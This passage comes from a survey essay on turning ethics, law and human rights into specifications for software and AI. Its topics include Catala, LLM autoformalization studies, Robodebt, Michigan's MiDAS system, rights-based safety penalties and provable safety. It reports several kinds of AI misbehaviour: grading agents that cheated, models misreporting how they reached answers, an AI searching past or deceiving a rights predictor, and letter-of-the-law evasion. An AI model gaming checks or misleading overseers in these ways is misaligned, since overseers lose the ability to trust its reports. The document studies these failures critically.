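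*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) offers a restricted form of English for such requirements. Its example requires the system to track a worker's location by GPS while the worker is in a dangerous area. Whoever writes a requirement must also list everyone it concerns, and each of them attaches one of Schwartz's values and a reason. The worker chooses freedom because she does not want the tracking to identify her, while the manager chooses authority in order to find out who was accountable for an accident.

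Software then computes a conflict score between 0 and 1 from the distance between the two values on Schwartz's map, where opposed values lie far apart. The worker and the manager get 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores. The manager and the product owner, who chose health, get about 0.27. Pfister and colleagues describe the score as a rough guide to what people should discuss first, not a measure of what is ethical.

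The score depends only on the values people pick, so it would still be 0.55 if the system filmed the worker in the changing room or if the company promised to delete the data every evening. The GPS requirement does not forbid the manager from using the data to punish slow workers, a danger that Pfister and colleagues raise. It also does not specify how the system detects that someone has entered a dangerous area. If the system uses GPS for that too, it has to track workers everywhere.

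Pfister and colleagues tried the language on 129 requirements that they had not used to build it. It could express 98 fully and 28 partly, but could not express the other 3. Some of the partial failures matter for privacy. Because the language cannot express periods such as "during the night", a requirement to count a user's steps during the day became one to track them every day, which could include nighttime. In a survey of 17 researchers and engineers, all but one found the tool for spotting conflicts potentially useful. The survey did not include the shop-floor workers whom such a system would track.

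### When the user refuses

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) considers a care robot whose user refuses her medication, so that respecting her autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. The paper maps the decision on a *decision ladder*, a diagram from research on human performance. On the way up, a timer goes off, the robot reminds the user, she refuses, and the robot checks whether the medicine is critical, like insulin, or not, like a vitamin tablet. The top of the ladder is for comparing the options and their consequences, and the way down lists the steps that carry out the choice.

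Townsend and colleagues leave the highest-level decisions to people. Before anyone uses the robot, stakeholders decide what it should do and write rules with defeaters, like ALMI's. One rule is that the robot does not give a non-critical medicine that the user refuses, unless she has refused it a set number of times, in which case the robot reports this to a supervisor. The stakeholders should choose as if they did not know whether they would be the patient. Having stakeholders write the rules makes it clear who is responsible, but the user may have had no part in writing them. Her part in the decision matters most for critical medicine, since many legal systems let a competent adult refuse even life-saving treatment. The case is hypothetical, and Townsend and colleagues do not claim that any particular choice is morally correct.

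Other designs let users change the rules. The program in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) updates its norms when a user's statements conflict. If a user says never to wake her and later says to wake her if her daughter calls, the program can treat the second statement as an exception. It answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every type of conflict in its model. A computer supplied the sentences, so the test doesn't show whether the program would understand an upset or confused patient.

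*Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) would give each person their own program, called a Connector, that states their values and negotiates for them. In a hospital with a triage robot, a patient could offer her place in the queue to someone older, and a clinician could set limits on how the hospital uses productivity data. A second program, the Mediator, checks the law and works out compromises, and an ethics committee audits both programs. The design is still only a proposal. It would also need a rule, because without one the Connector could give up a patient's place on the prediction that she would agree, which is the same problem that Gibbard's rule created for Prude.

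### Rules that members can change

None of the work described so far specifies who may change the rules of the whole system. *Self-governing systems* (2025), which builds on work by the engineer Jeremy Pitt and the political scientist Josiah Ober, calls a system self-governing if its members agree on its rules and can change them. In one example, software and office workers manage a shared workspace. The software turns off lights and heating to save energy, and the workers turn them back on. If the workers can only choose among settings that the software offers, they have lost much of their control even though they make every choice. If an outside owner decides everything, the system is not self-governing.

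The paper lists eight features that such a system needs to last. They include terms for joining, procedures for changing the rules while the system runs, reliable monitoring of compliance, penalties that members can appeal against, and recognised rights that limit what the rules may do. Without these limits, the rules may become inconsistent as members change them, and a majority could vote to abolish appeals. The people also have priority over the software. Expulsion for breaking a rule affects a person differently from a program, so identical rules would not treat them equally.

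Members must also give informed, meaningful and revocable consent to the rules. A designer can specify part of this exactly, for example that a member can leave at any time and that the system then stops processing her data. Whether she is free to leave in practice depends on circumstances outside the system. One clinic, for example, refused appointments to patients who left the consent box empty.

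## Can law be translated into code, and what has happened when it was?

Programmers routinely translate law into code for the software that tax offices and benefits agencies use to calculate what people owe or receive. *Rules as code* is the practice of doing this openly, by writing legal rules in a form that computers can execute, ideally while legislators are still drafting them. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* arranges such projects by how much they change the law. At one end, drafters use code to look for gaps and contradictions in a bill, and parliament still passes an ordinary text. Further along, an agency runs the code on real cases. The Dutch tax authority does this with RegelSpraak, a restricted version of Dutch in which every rule has the form "result if condition". At the far end, the code itself would be the law.

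### A benefit rule with an exception

Statutes tend to state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. In most programming languages, the programmer has to merge them into one chain of conditions, which makes it hard to tell which line of code comes from which article. Catala, a language designed for French fiscal law, keeps the rule and its exceptions separate. A programmer and a lawyer work side by side and put each piece of code next to the passage it translates.

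Suppose a child benefit law has two articles:

1. A household receives €100 a month for each dependent child.
2. If the household's income exceeds €60,000 a year, it receives €50 a month for each dependent child instead.

In slightly simplified Catala, this becomes:

```
definition amount equals 100 * children

exception definition amount
  under condition income > 60000
  consequence equals 50 * children
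```

The first definition is the default, which the program uses if no exception applies. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses that instead. If two apply, it stops and reports a conflict. A household with two children therefore gets €200 on an income of €45,000 and €100 on an income of €70,000.

Suppose parliament adds a third article, which gives €150 per child to any household with a disabled child. The programmer adds a second exception without changing the existing code. A family with a disabled child and an income of €70,000 meets both exceptions, so the program reports a conflict. In an ordinary chain of conditions, whichever test the programmer happened to put first would decide the family's benefit, perhaps without anyone noticing. SLEEC rules resolve such conflicts by giving the last defeater precedence. In Catala, a lawyer has to decide which article takes precedence,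 and the programmer then records that decision in the code.

Catala does not help interpret the words in the conditions. The two articles leave open whether "income" means this year's or last year's, and whether a child who spends alternate weeks with each parent is "dependent" on both.

### What encoding French law revealed

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) encodes the whole calculation of French family benefits. The program determines which children count, based on their age and income, and then calculates the amount, which a 2015 reform lowered for wealthy households. It is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

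They compared the result with OpenFisca, an existing open-source model of the French tax and benefit system, and found that OpenFisca had left out the rule exempting families with one child in the overseas territories from the income cap. Comparing two independent encodings is evidently a good way to find mistakes, though it would not reveal a mistake that both teams had made.

French income tax posed a different problem, because the tax authority had been calculating it with its own program since around 1990. Merigoux, Protzenko and Raphaël Monat started from that program instead of the statute. The authority had published most of it but not the part that repeats the calculation several times for one household, so the researchers reconstructed that part and checked the result against the authority's private test cases. Agreement with those tests shows that the new program matches the old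 one, but not that either matches the statute.

Merigoux and colleagues also proved that the main steps of Catala's compiler are correct, so the running program does what the Catala text specifies. No similar proof can connect the Catala text to the statute, because the statute has no formal meaning. Diver therefore supports treating such code as one interpretation of the law, not a translation. Only a court can settle what a statute means, and it may do so years after an agency has started using the code.

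### Tax forms and language models

Encoding law by hand is expensive. Direct File, the US government's free tax filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build. Several research groups have therefore tried *autoformalization*, in which a language model translates ordinary language into a formal one.

The best results so far come from tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had seven models turn 26 American tax forms and their instructions into programs. Each cell on a form that requires a calculation becomes a separate function. The system runs the functions on sample returns that people have filled in, and wherever a cell comes out wrong, the model rewrites that cell's function. The researchers then freeze the program and test it on returns that accountants wrote and the model has never seen. For the 2025 tax year, the share of returns with every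 cell correct was:

| Model | Fills in the return itself, with web search | Writes a program in one attempt | Repairs the program cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 72.5% |

The smallest model, Qwen 3.6 8B, got no return fully right with either programming method. The two Claude models did better with ordinary debugging (95% and 92.5%) than with cell-by-cell repair.

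Most of GPT-6's gain came from writing a program in the first place. On the 2024 forms, its first attempt was already right on all 51 test returns. The size of its gain for 2025 is less certain than the table suggests. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but no whole number of returns out of 51 gives 66.0%, so the table's columns probably use slightly different sets.

The test returns also exercised only about 73% of the program's branches, so a perfect score leaves the rest untested. Han and colleagues picked 50 cells at random and tried to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's function for each was equivalent to the one in a program written by people. They succeeded for 43. The model was wrong in six of the other seven. In the last, the human program gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000, so a test that treated the human program as the truth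 would have marked the model's correct answer as a mistake.

Han and colleagues print a function with an error that tests can miss. It caps the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000, lowers the cap by 30% of income above $500,000, and never lowers it below $10,000. The tax rule uses *modified* adjusted gross income, which includes certain foreign earnings that ordinary adjusted gross income leaves out. The function uses the ordinary figure, and a comment in the code treats the two as roughly the same. That is true for most people, but a taxpayer with $480,000 of ordinary adjusted gross income and $100,000 of excluded foreign earnings has a cap of $16,000 under the rule and $40,000 under the function. Only a test that includes such a taxpayer will catch the error.

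Tax forms are also an unusually easy kind of law for the model to handle. Officials have already done the hardest part of the work by interpreting the statute and breaking it into small steps for ordinary taxpayers.

### When models read the same article differently

Articles of EU law leave more of that work to the reader. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) gave ten provisions to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model turned each provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions that leads to one outcome, such as "this practice is prohibited". Claude Opus 4.6 then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, and a solver listed every combination of facts on which two trees gave different outcomes.

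This produced 90 trees and 360 pairs. In 304 of the pairs, the trees had enough in common for a useful comparison, and only about half of these pairs gave the same outcome in every case. Even among the quarter of all pairs that shared the most structure, only 42% did.

Some disagreements between models reflect real uncertainty in the law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that sort people by biometric data to infer their race, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Vernie and Grabmair's method generated the case of a company that sells police forces a system for inferring race from faces. Four models' trees allowed it because they treated any use in law enforcement as exempt. The other four prohibited it because they also required that the police had acquired the data lawfully. Lawyers disagree about the same sentence. The European Commission's interpretation in its guidelines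 differs from that of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. An agency that used only one model would have taken a side in this dispute, possibly without knowing it existed.

Other disagreements are plain mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Kimi K2.5 counted a term as not negotiated only if the trader had both drafted it in advance and failed to prove negotiation, but either condition is enough. In the test case, a gym manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and cannot prove that the customer negotiated it. Kimi's tree let the clause stand, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 classified it as unfair.

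GLM-5.1 reached the right result here, but it shared a different mistake with Kimi. Both treated the advance-drafting test as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, although the directive gives it only as one standard case. Comparing the two trees cannot reveal a mistake that both contain. The models saw only the text of each article, without the guidelines and case law a lawyer would consult, so they may do better with more material.

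### Checking a translation by translating it back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to find translation errors without a second model or a correct answer to compare with. A model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the method uses a model to locate and repair the faulty step.

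They tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2:

| Rules and translating model | Formulas agree before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 45% | 85% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61% | 83% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62% | 86% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was bad at locating its own errors and nearly always picked the first step. When Claude picked the step instead and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

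The two formulas can match and still both be wrong. For example, the rule might be "a driver must stop for a school bus unless a barrier separates the two directions of traffic". If the first formula omits the barrier exception, the English version will omit it too, and so will the second formula.

To estimate how often meaning changes even when the formulas agree, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate language model compare the original rules with the English versions. It flagged a serious change in about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29% of those whose formulas did not, but this second model is unreliable on legal text. One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the check. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the rule and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were also faithful, which suggests that the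 fault often lay in the translation back. These figures are rough, with only one judge and 25 rules, but they support using the check to decide which rules a lawyer should read first, not which ones to skip.

### Valid code that gets a right wrong

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote a short case about a GDPR article, a rule for deciding it and a list of facts. Four other agents scored the case, the syntax, the logic and the law from 0 to 100, and the sample passed if the average was at least 70. This is a lenient test for a legal database, because a sample that scored 10 for the law and 95 for each of the other three would average about 74 and pass.

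Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning chose 120 of the clearest samples from the 400 that passed and sorted them into good and bad. A legal expert reviewed their work. The study shows how translation fails, but Nguyen and colleagues do not name the models or give a success rate, so readers cannot tell how often it fails.

In one of the bad cases, a woman asks a fitness company for her data so that she can move to a competitor. The GDPR gives her a right to this. The generated rule makes a confirmed identity one of the conditions for the right, so under the program she has no right until the company has checked who she is. In law, she has the right before the check, which affects only when the company must hand over the data. A company that used this rule could refuse her request when it should have asked for her passport.

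In another case, a manufacturer hires a medical service to examine its machine operators. The service may process their health data under an exception for occupational medicine. The manufacturer's personnel department then wants the workers' anxiety scores and medication records. The coded rule treats the whole programme as one activity and has no variable for who is processing the data, so it wrongly extends the exception to the personnel department. This error can occur even when every condition in the rule is true and its logic is valid.

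The translation worked best where a right depends on a short list of explicit conditions. It was less reliable for absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to do something. Some agents also cheated when the expected answer was "no" by extracting no facts from the case, which worked because the program treats every missing fact as not established.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

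Legal texts leave out much of what their readers take for granted. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this using confidentiality agreements rather than statutes. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. One clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer would probably infer that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. The clause does not strictly imply this, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

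When the researchers relabelled their examples by strict logic, 89 labels changed from a definite answer to "neither". Trained annotators agreed on 81% of examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause was sufficient without some extra assumption. A formal translation can misstate what the parties agreed to whether it includes such assumptions or leaves them out.

Wang and colleagues also found that models misreport how they reach their answers. They had five models translate the examples into logic and then answer by running a solver. All five sometimes attributed a definite answer to the solver when it actually gave "neither" on the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, which drops to 28.6% if inputs that failed to run are excluded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% when it gave the answer itself and 74.5% when the researchers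 ran the solver, so the less faithful method looked better on the benchmark. All five models are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. An agency can avoid the problem by taking the answer directly from the solver.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits. Its central formula was simple but did not follow the law. Australian benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave totals for longer periods, often a year. The scheme spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income people had reported.

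Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, which is A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, and truthfully reports no income. The average is

$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. To see what this does to her benefits, take an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200:

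| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | A$200 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,200, although she owes nothing. The division is correct, but the method wrongly assumes that everyone's income is steady. Testing it on people with steady incomes would not have revealed the error, and people who need benefits for part of a year are especially likely to have uneven incomes.

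The scheme also left people to disprove the debts themselves. Before Robodebt, staff usually asked an employer for details when the records did not match. Under the scheme, a person who did not supply payslips, sometimes from years earlier, could receive a debt based on the average alone.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would require a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose this. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts because averaging did not prove them, but the agency neither appealed nor changed its method.

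When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid some A$751 million, which the government agreed to refund. The settlement added A$112 million but did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026, the court approved a second settlement. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Some people went without food because of their debts, and others died by suicide.

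AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of 2026. In September, Parliament passed a law to keep them from counting as income (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without it, the compensation could have reduced people's benefits again.

### Michigan's fraud system

The US state of Michigan had a similar failure with unemployment benefits. In October 2013, it introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could spread earnings evenly over weeks in which a person had not worked. When the records did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could record the case as fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the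 disputed sum.

Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered message is poor evidence of intent. MiDAS in effect treated a missing answer as an admission of fraud, whereas the generated GDPR rules treat a missing fact as not established. The choice of default determines who has to prove what, though it can look like a technical detail.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings that had involved staff and found that 44% were wrong. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

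### Would a better translation have helped?

A better translation of the law into code would have helped with Universal Credit, a British benefit that claimants manage online. Diver cites a Child Poverty Action Group report that found the software diverged from the legislation. The design also prevented staff from working around the problem, for example by accepting a claim earlier than usual where fairness required it. The legislation was in force, so programmers could correct the code to match it.

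Robodebt's software did what the policy required, and the policy was unlawful. A more exact translation of the policy would have produced the same false debts. A formal version of the *statute* could have exposed the mismatch, because a solver comparing it with the policy's formula would quickly have found someone like the woman who worked for half the year. But the government's lawyers had already identified the problem in 2014, so another warning might have had no more effect.

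Review can also protect people when the code or the policy is wrong, provided that they can dispute a decision before they have to pay. Involving a person is not enough, since many of Michigan's findings were wrong even in cases that staff had handled. The reviewer also has to check the facts, for example by asking the employer which weeks the claimant worked.

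## Could human rights serve as a safety specification for advanced AI?

Robodebt's formula failed people whose incomes did not fit its assumptions. An AI system that plans and acts in many settings will meet far more situations that nobody described in advance. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that every such system respect a short list of human rights, whatever its job. Their test is whether a particular adjudication system, such as a court, would judge that the AI's behaviour complies with human rights, not whether the behaviour satisfies a formula. In each case, the court asks which rights are relevant, whether the AI's conduct interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference.

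The court would hear few cases. The AI would learn to predict its verdicts and drop any plan that the court would probably condemn.

### Why only negative rights?

*Negative* rights, such as the right not to be tortured, protect people from interference, while *positive* rights entitle them to something, such as an education. Bajgar and Horenovsky restrict their proposal to negative rights and would start with life, security of the person, property and freedom from torture. They see no reason why every AI system should have to supply health care or pensions, since the duty to provide things naturally falls on the state.

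Their other reason is that governments might agree on negative rights. Countries disagree about values in general, but nearly all of them protect life and property. *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a short version of the proposal, calls this an *overlapping consensus*, John Rawls's term for agreement among people who have different religious, ethical or political reasons for it. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even authoritarian governments to agree, since no government wants machines violating rights of their own accord. Such agreement is plausible for accidents but less so for systems that violate rights on a government's orders. The proposal sets military and security uses aside.

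They also want to separate limits from goals. A household robot whose goal is to keep a house clean could achieve it by keeping the inhabitants out. Owners will want different goals, but the limits can be the same for everyone. A regulator can therefore impose the limits without deciding what AI should be used for, and developers of similar systems can share safety software.

Limits of this kind do not require an AI to help anyone. If the care robot ALMI stands next to a user who has fallen and never calls for support, it interferes with nobody. Its duty to call must come from its goals or from another rule. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that their limits solve only part of the problem.

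### Turning a verdict into a penalty

Because the AI cannot be certain of a verdict, the predictor estimates an expected penalty based on how likely and how serious a violation would be. The AI subtracts this penalty from the reward for its task, and a threshold blocks the riskiest plans altogether. The threshold cannot be zero, since almost every action carries some risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of cars, which killed about 1.3 people per 10,000 registered vehicles in the United States in 2018.

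The penalty must be large enough that no success at the task can outweigh it. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $q$ the highest acceptable probability of a violation, the penalty should be

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{q}$$

With a maximum reward of 100 and an acceptable risk of 1%, the penalty is 10,000. A plan with a 2% risk then scores at most 100 − 200 = −100, so the AI does better by doing nothing. Bajgar and Horenovsky's published formula replaces $q$ with the probability with which the system should *respect* the right. As written, a target of 99% gives a penalty of only about 101, and a plan with a 50% risk of violating the right could still score 49.5. They presumably meant the probability of a violation.

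The method also requires a maximum reward, because a large enough success would otherwise outweigh any penalty. Some goals have no natural maximum, and imposing one changes them. In Bajgar and Horenovsky's example, an owner wants as many happy descendants as possible, and the designer compresses the scale so that 100 descendants count as 90 points and 1,000 as 99. The owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100, but on the new scale the chance of 1,000 is worth only 24.75 points and the chance of 100 is worth 45.

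### Novel cases and conflicting rights

An AI that predicts court verdicts needs examples of verdicts to learn from. The European Court of Human Rights has issued more than 60,000 judgments, but past cases mostly concern people, companies and governments, not machines. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect private firms to supply much of the training data by estimating how a court would probably rule, as law firms now do for clients. The AI would then learn mostly from the firms' estimates, and a firm that depends on developers for its income has a reason to make lenient ones. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore want strict public oversight of these firms.

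Bajgar and Horenovsky tried the idea on GPT-3, an early large language model. They described a plan for a recommender system to feed users conspiracy theories because believers click more predictably. GPT-3's answer was that this violates freedom of thought. They don't claim that GPT-3 could do this reliably. Even a much better model's answer would only be a guess if no court had ruled on anything similar.

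Under one proposal, an AI that is unsure what to do would choose an action people have already approved, ask for help, or do nothing if that is safe. If countries interpret a right differently, the AI can avoid anything that any of them would consider a violation. This is cautious, but it applies the strictest country's interpretation everywhere.

Rights also conflict. Courts weigh most of them against each other case by case, though a few, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute. Bajgar and Horenovsky hope that AI can learn this weighing from examples. If the patient with dementia tries to leave the house at three in the morning, Wright's program would list the possible outcomes and leave the choice to an authority. A predictor could immediately estimate, say, a 70% probability that a court would approve of locking the door. But a 30% risk of violating her liberty is far above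 any sensible threshold, so the robot leaves the door open. This violates no negative right, even if she freezes outside, so the rule against interfering settles the conflict and the weighing has no effect.

Defining rights by a court's verdicts gives engineers a definite target, but it also makes each verdict correct by definition until someone overturns it. If the court has misunderstood a right, the AI's specification will include the mistake. Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that they use rights as a practical legal instrument rather than a moral concept, and they want countries to be able to amend the underlying convention.

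### Searching past the judge

A predictor's errors matter more as the AI gets better at searching for plans. Suppose the predictor catches 99.9% of the plans that would violate a right and its errors are independent of each other:

| Violating plans the AI considers | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

If plans that violate rights also tend to earn the most reward, the AI will choose a violating plan that the predictor missed. A predictor that is adequate for a weak planner can therefore be nearly useless for a strong one.

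Bajgar and Horenovsky want developers to train the AI on reward and penalty together, so that it has no separate filter to trick. This probably helps, but the problem in the table remains, because a plan whose penalty the predictor underestimates still gets a higher combined score than it should.

The AI could also try to persuade or deceive the court if it benefits from the court's approval. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this one of their main open challenges and suggest adapting an idea from Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. The AI submits each plan with a forecast of its consequences, and a random draw decides whether the plan goes ahead. If it does, people compare the forecast with what happens. Otherwise, a later court with better tools judges the plan from the forecast. A plan that was never carried out cannot have influenced that court, but a misleading forecast still could. The method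 also blocks some good plans at random.

### Proving that an AI is safe

Other researchers want a proof in place of a prediction. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A "guaranteed safe" AI would come with three things:

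- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

In Jackson's scheme, the world model provides the explicit assumptions $E$ on which the proof depends. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally, as long as the verifier can establish that the AI's actions satisfy the specification.

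If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that someone has proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

After 1,000 steps, this is about 37% with an error rate of one in a thousand and about 99.9% with an error rate of one in a million.

Writing the specification is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to humans, a requirement stated in English that has yet to be formalised. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A proxy for harm may match people's judgments in ordinary situations but stop matching them once an AI optimises for it. Learning the specification from human choices does not solve this, since different sets of preferences can explain the same choices and the learned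 result is usually hard to inspect. The prospects are better where engineers can specify the behaviour of a whole system. For example, they can state that a car must not hit anyone, even though they cannot formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

People are also hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the AI is safe whichever of them happens. Suppose a robot hands a patient her tablets for the week. If the list includes her taking them all at once, nobody can prove the robot safe. If the modeller leaves this out, the proof may succeed, but it then depends on assuming she won't do it. A critic can at least find that assumption in the model, which is harder when a predictor has learned it from training data.

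Some critics object that the world is too complex to model at all. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reason to think that an AI could have such a model, but not that people could check it.

### Cheaper proofs, same specification

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controllable superhuman AI. In their design, powerful AI would run only as code that carries a proof of its own compliance, and computer chips would be built to run nothing else. Drones and DNA synthesizers would also check proofs before acting.

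Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from them. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. This works for a complete description of a finite machine. However, a property can have a proof that nobody has found yet, and a real machine can do things its description leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want formal models of hardware for this reason, but those models would also have to match the machine.

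They divide the work into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones. They wanted people to keep control of the specification and AI to help make it complete.

AI has since become far better at proving theorems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The release included a formal version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, again with the main result in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Checking such proofs takes little effort,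 and nobody has to trust the AI that found them. The same abilities should make it much easier to prove things about software.

Mathematicians had stated both conjectures exactly, long before AI settled them. For human rights, the statement is the unfinished part. Suppose the specification for a care robot is that it must never restrain a patient, and the engineers define restraint as holding her body. An AI may quickly prove that the robot complies, though it can still lock her in. A stronger prover would only find this proof faster. AI can also help with the definition, for instance by generating cases on which two candidate definitions disagree, but someone still has to decide whether a locked door counts. (Even Kornai and colleagues' plan to derive the specification from rationality starts from disputable axioms.)

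Making proofs easier to produce is already useful where people can state exactly what they want. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest computers that nobody can access without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues add DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. Such requirements help protect privacy and life without defining either. They also have gaps, since a list of known pathogens does not cover a newly designed one.

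### Following the law

Legislators and courts have already specified much of what counts as acceptable behaviour, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should use this work. The survey describes three approaches. First, an AI can obey the rules that would apply to a person in its place, whether or not those rules formally bind machines. Second, it can interpret unclear instructions using lawyers' methods, such as comparison with earlier cases. Third, developers can borrow legal structures, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, to define how an AI should treat its user. *Law-following AI*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025, belongs to the first approach and could include changing the law to impose duties on AI systems directly.

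The law is far more detailed than a short list of rights. It covers fraud, copyright and insider trading, and legislatures and courts keep revising it. In a democracy, it also has a legitimacy that a company's own rules for its AI lack. Kolt and colleagues treat legal compliance as a minimum, not the whole of ethics. But a developer must still choose whose law applies when the user, the server and the people affected are in different countries.

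Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned AI would not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide, and they suggest international human rights as one possible standard for overriding domestic law. But Bajgar and Horenovsky define a right by what an adjudication system would decide, and they expect enforcement to rely mainly on national courts. If the courts that uphold an unjust law also decide what rights mean, appealing to rights gives the AI no grounds to override that law. An international court could help, but only if governments accept its rulings.

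Perfect obedience can also be undesirable. Kolt and colleagues mention a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency, when most people would excuse a human driver for breaking it.

An AI can also follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Suppose a law requires a health app to offer patients a way to withdraw consent, and an AI with the goal of sharing more data puts the button seven menus deep. Kolt and colleagues want AI to respect the spirit of the law too, perhaps by treating law as a standard for its own conduct and not just as a list of penalties to avoid. To recognize the problem with the hidden button, the AI has to understand that the law is meant to give patients control, and how much effort is too much to ask of them. This is van de Poel's question about what privacy means. Precedent narrows the question, since a court may already have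 ruled on hidden buttons, but if no court has, the AI still has to interpret the value itself.

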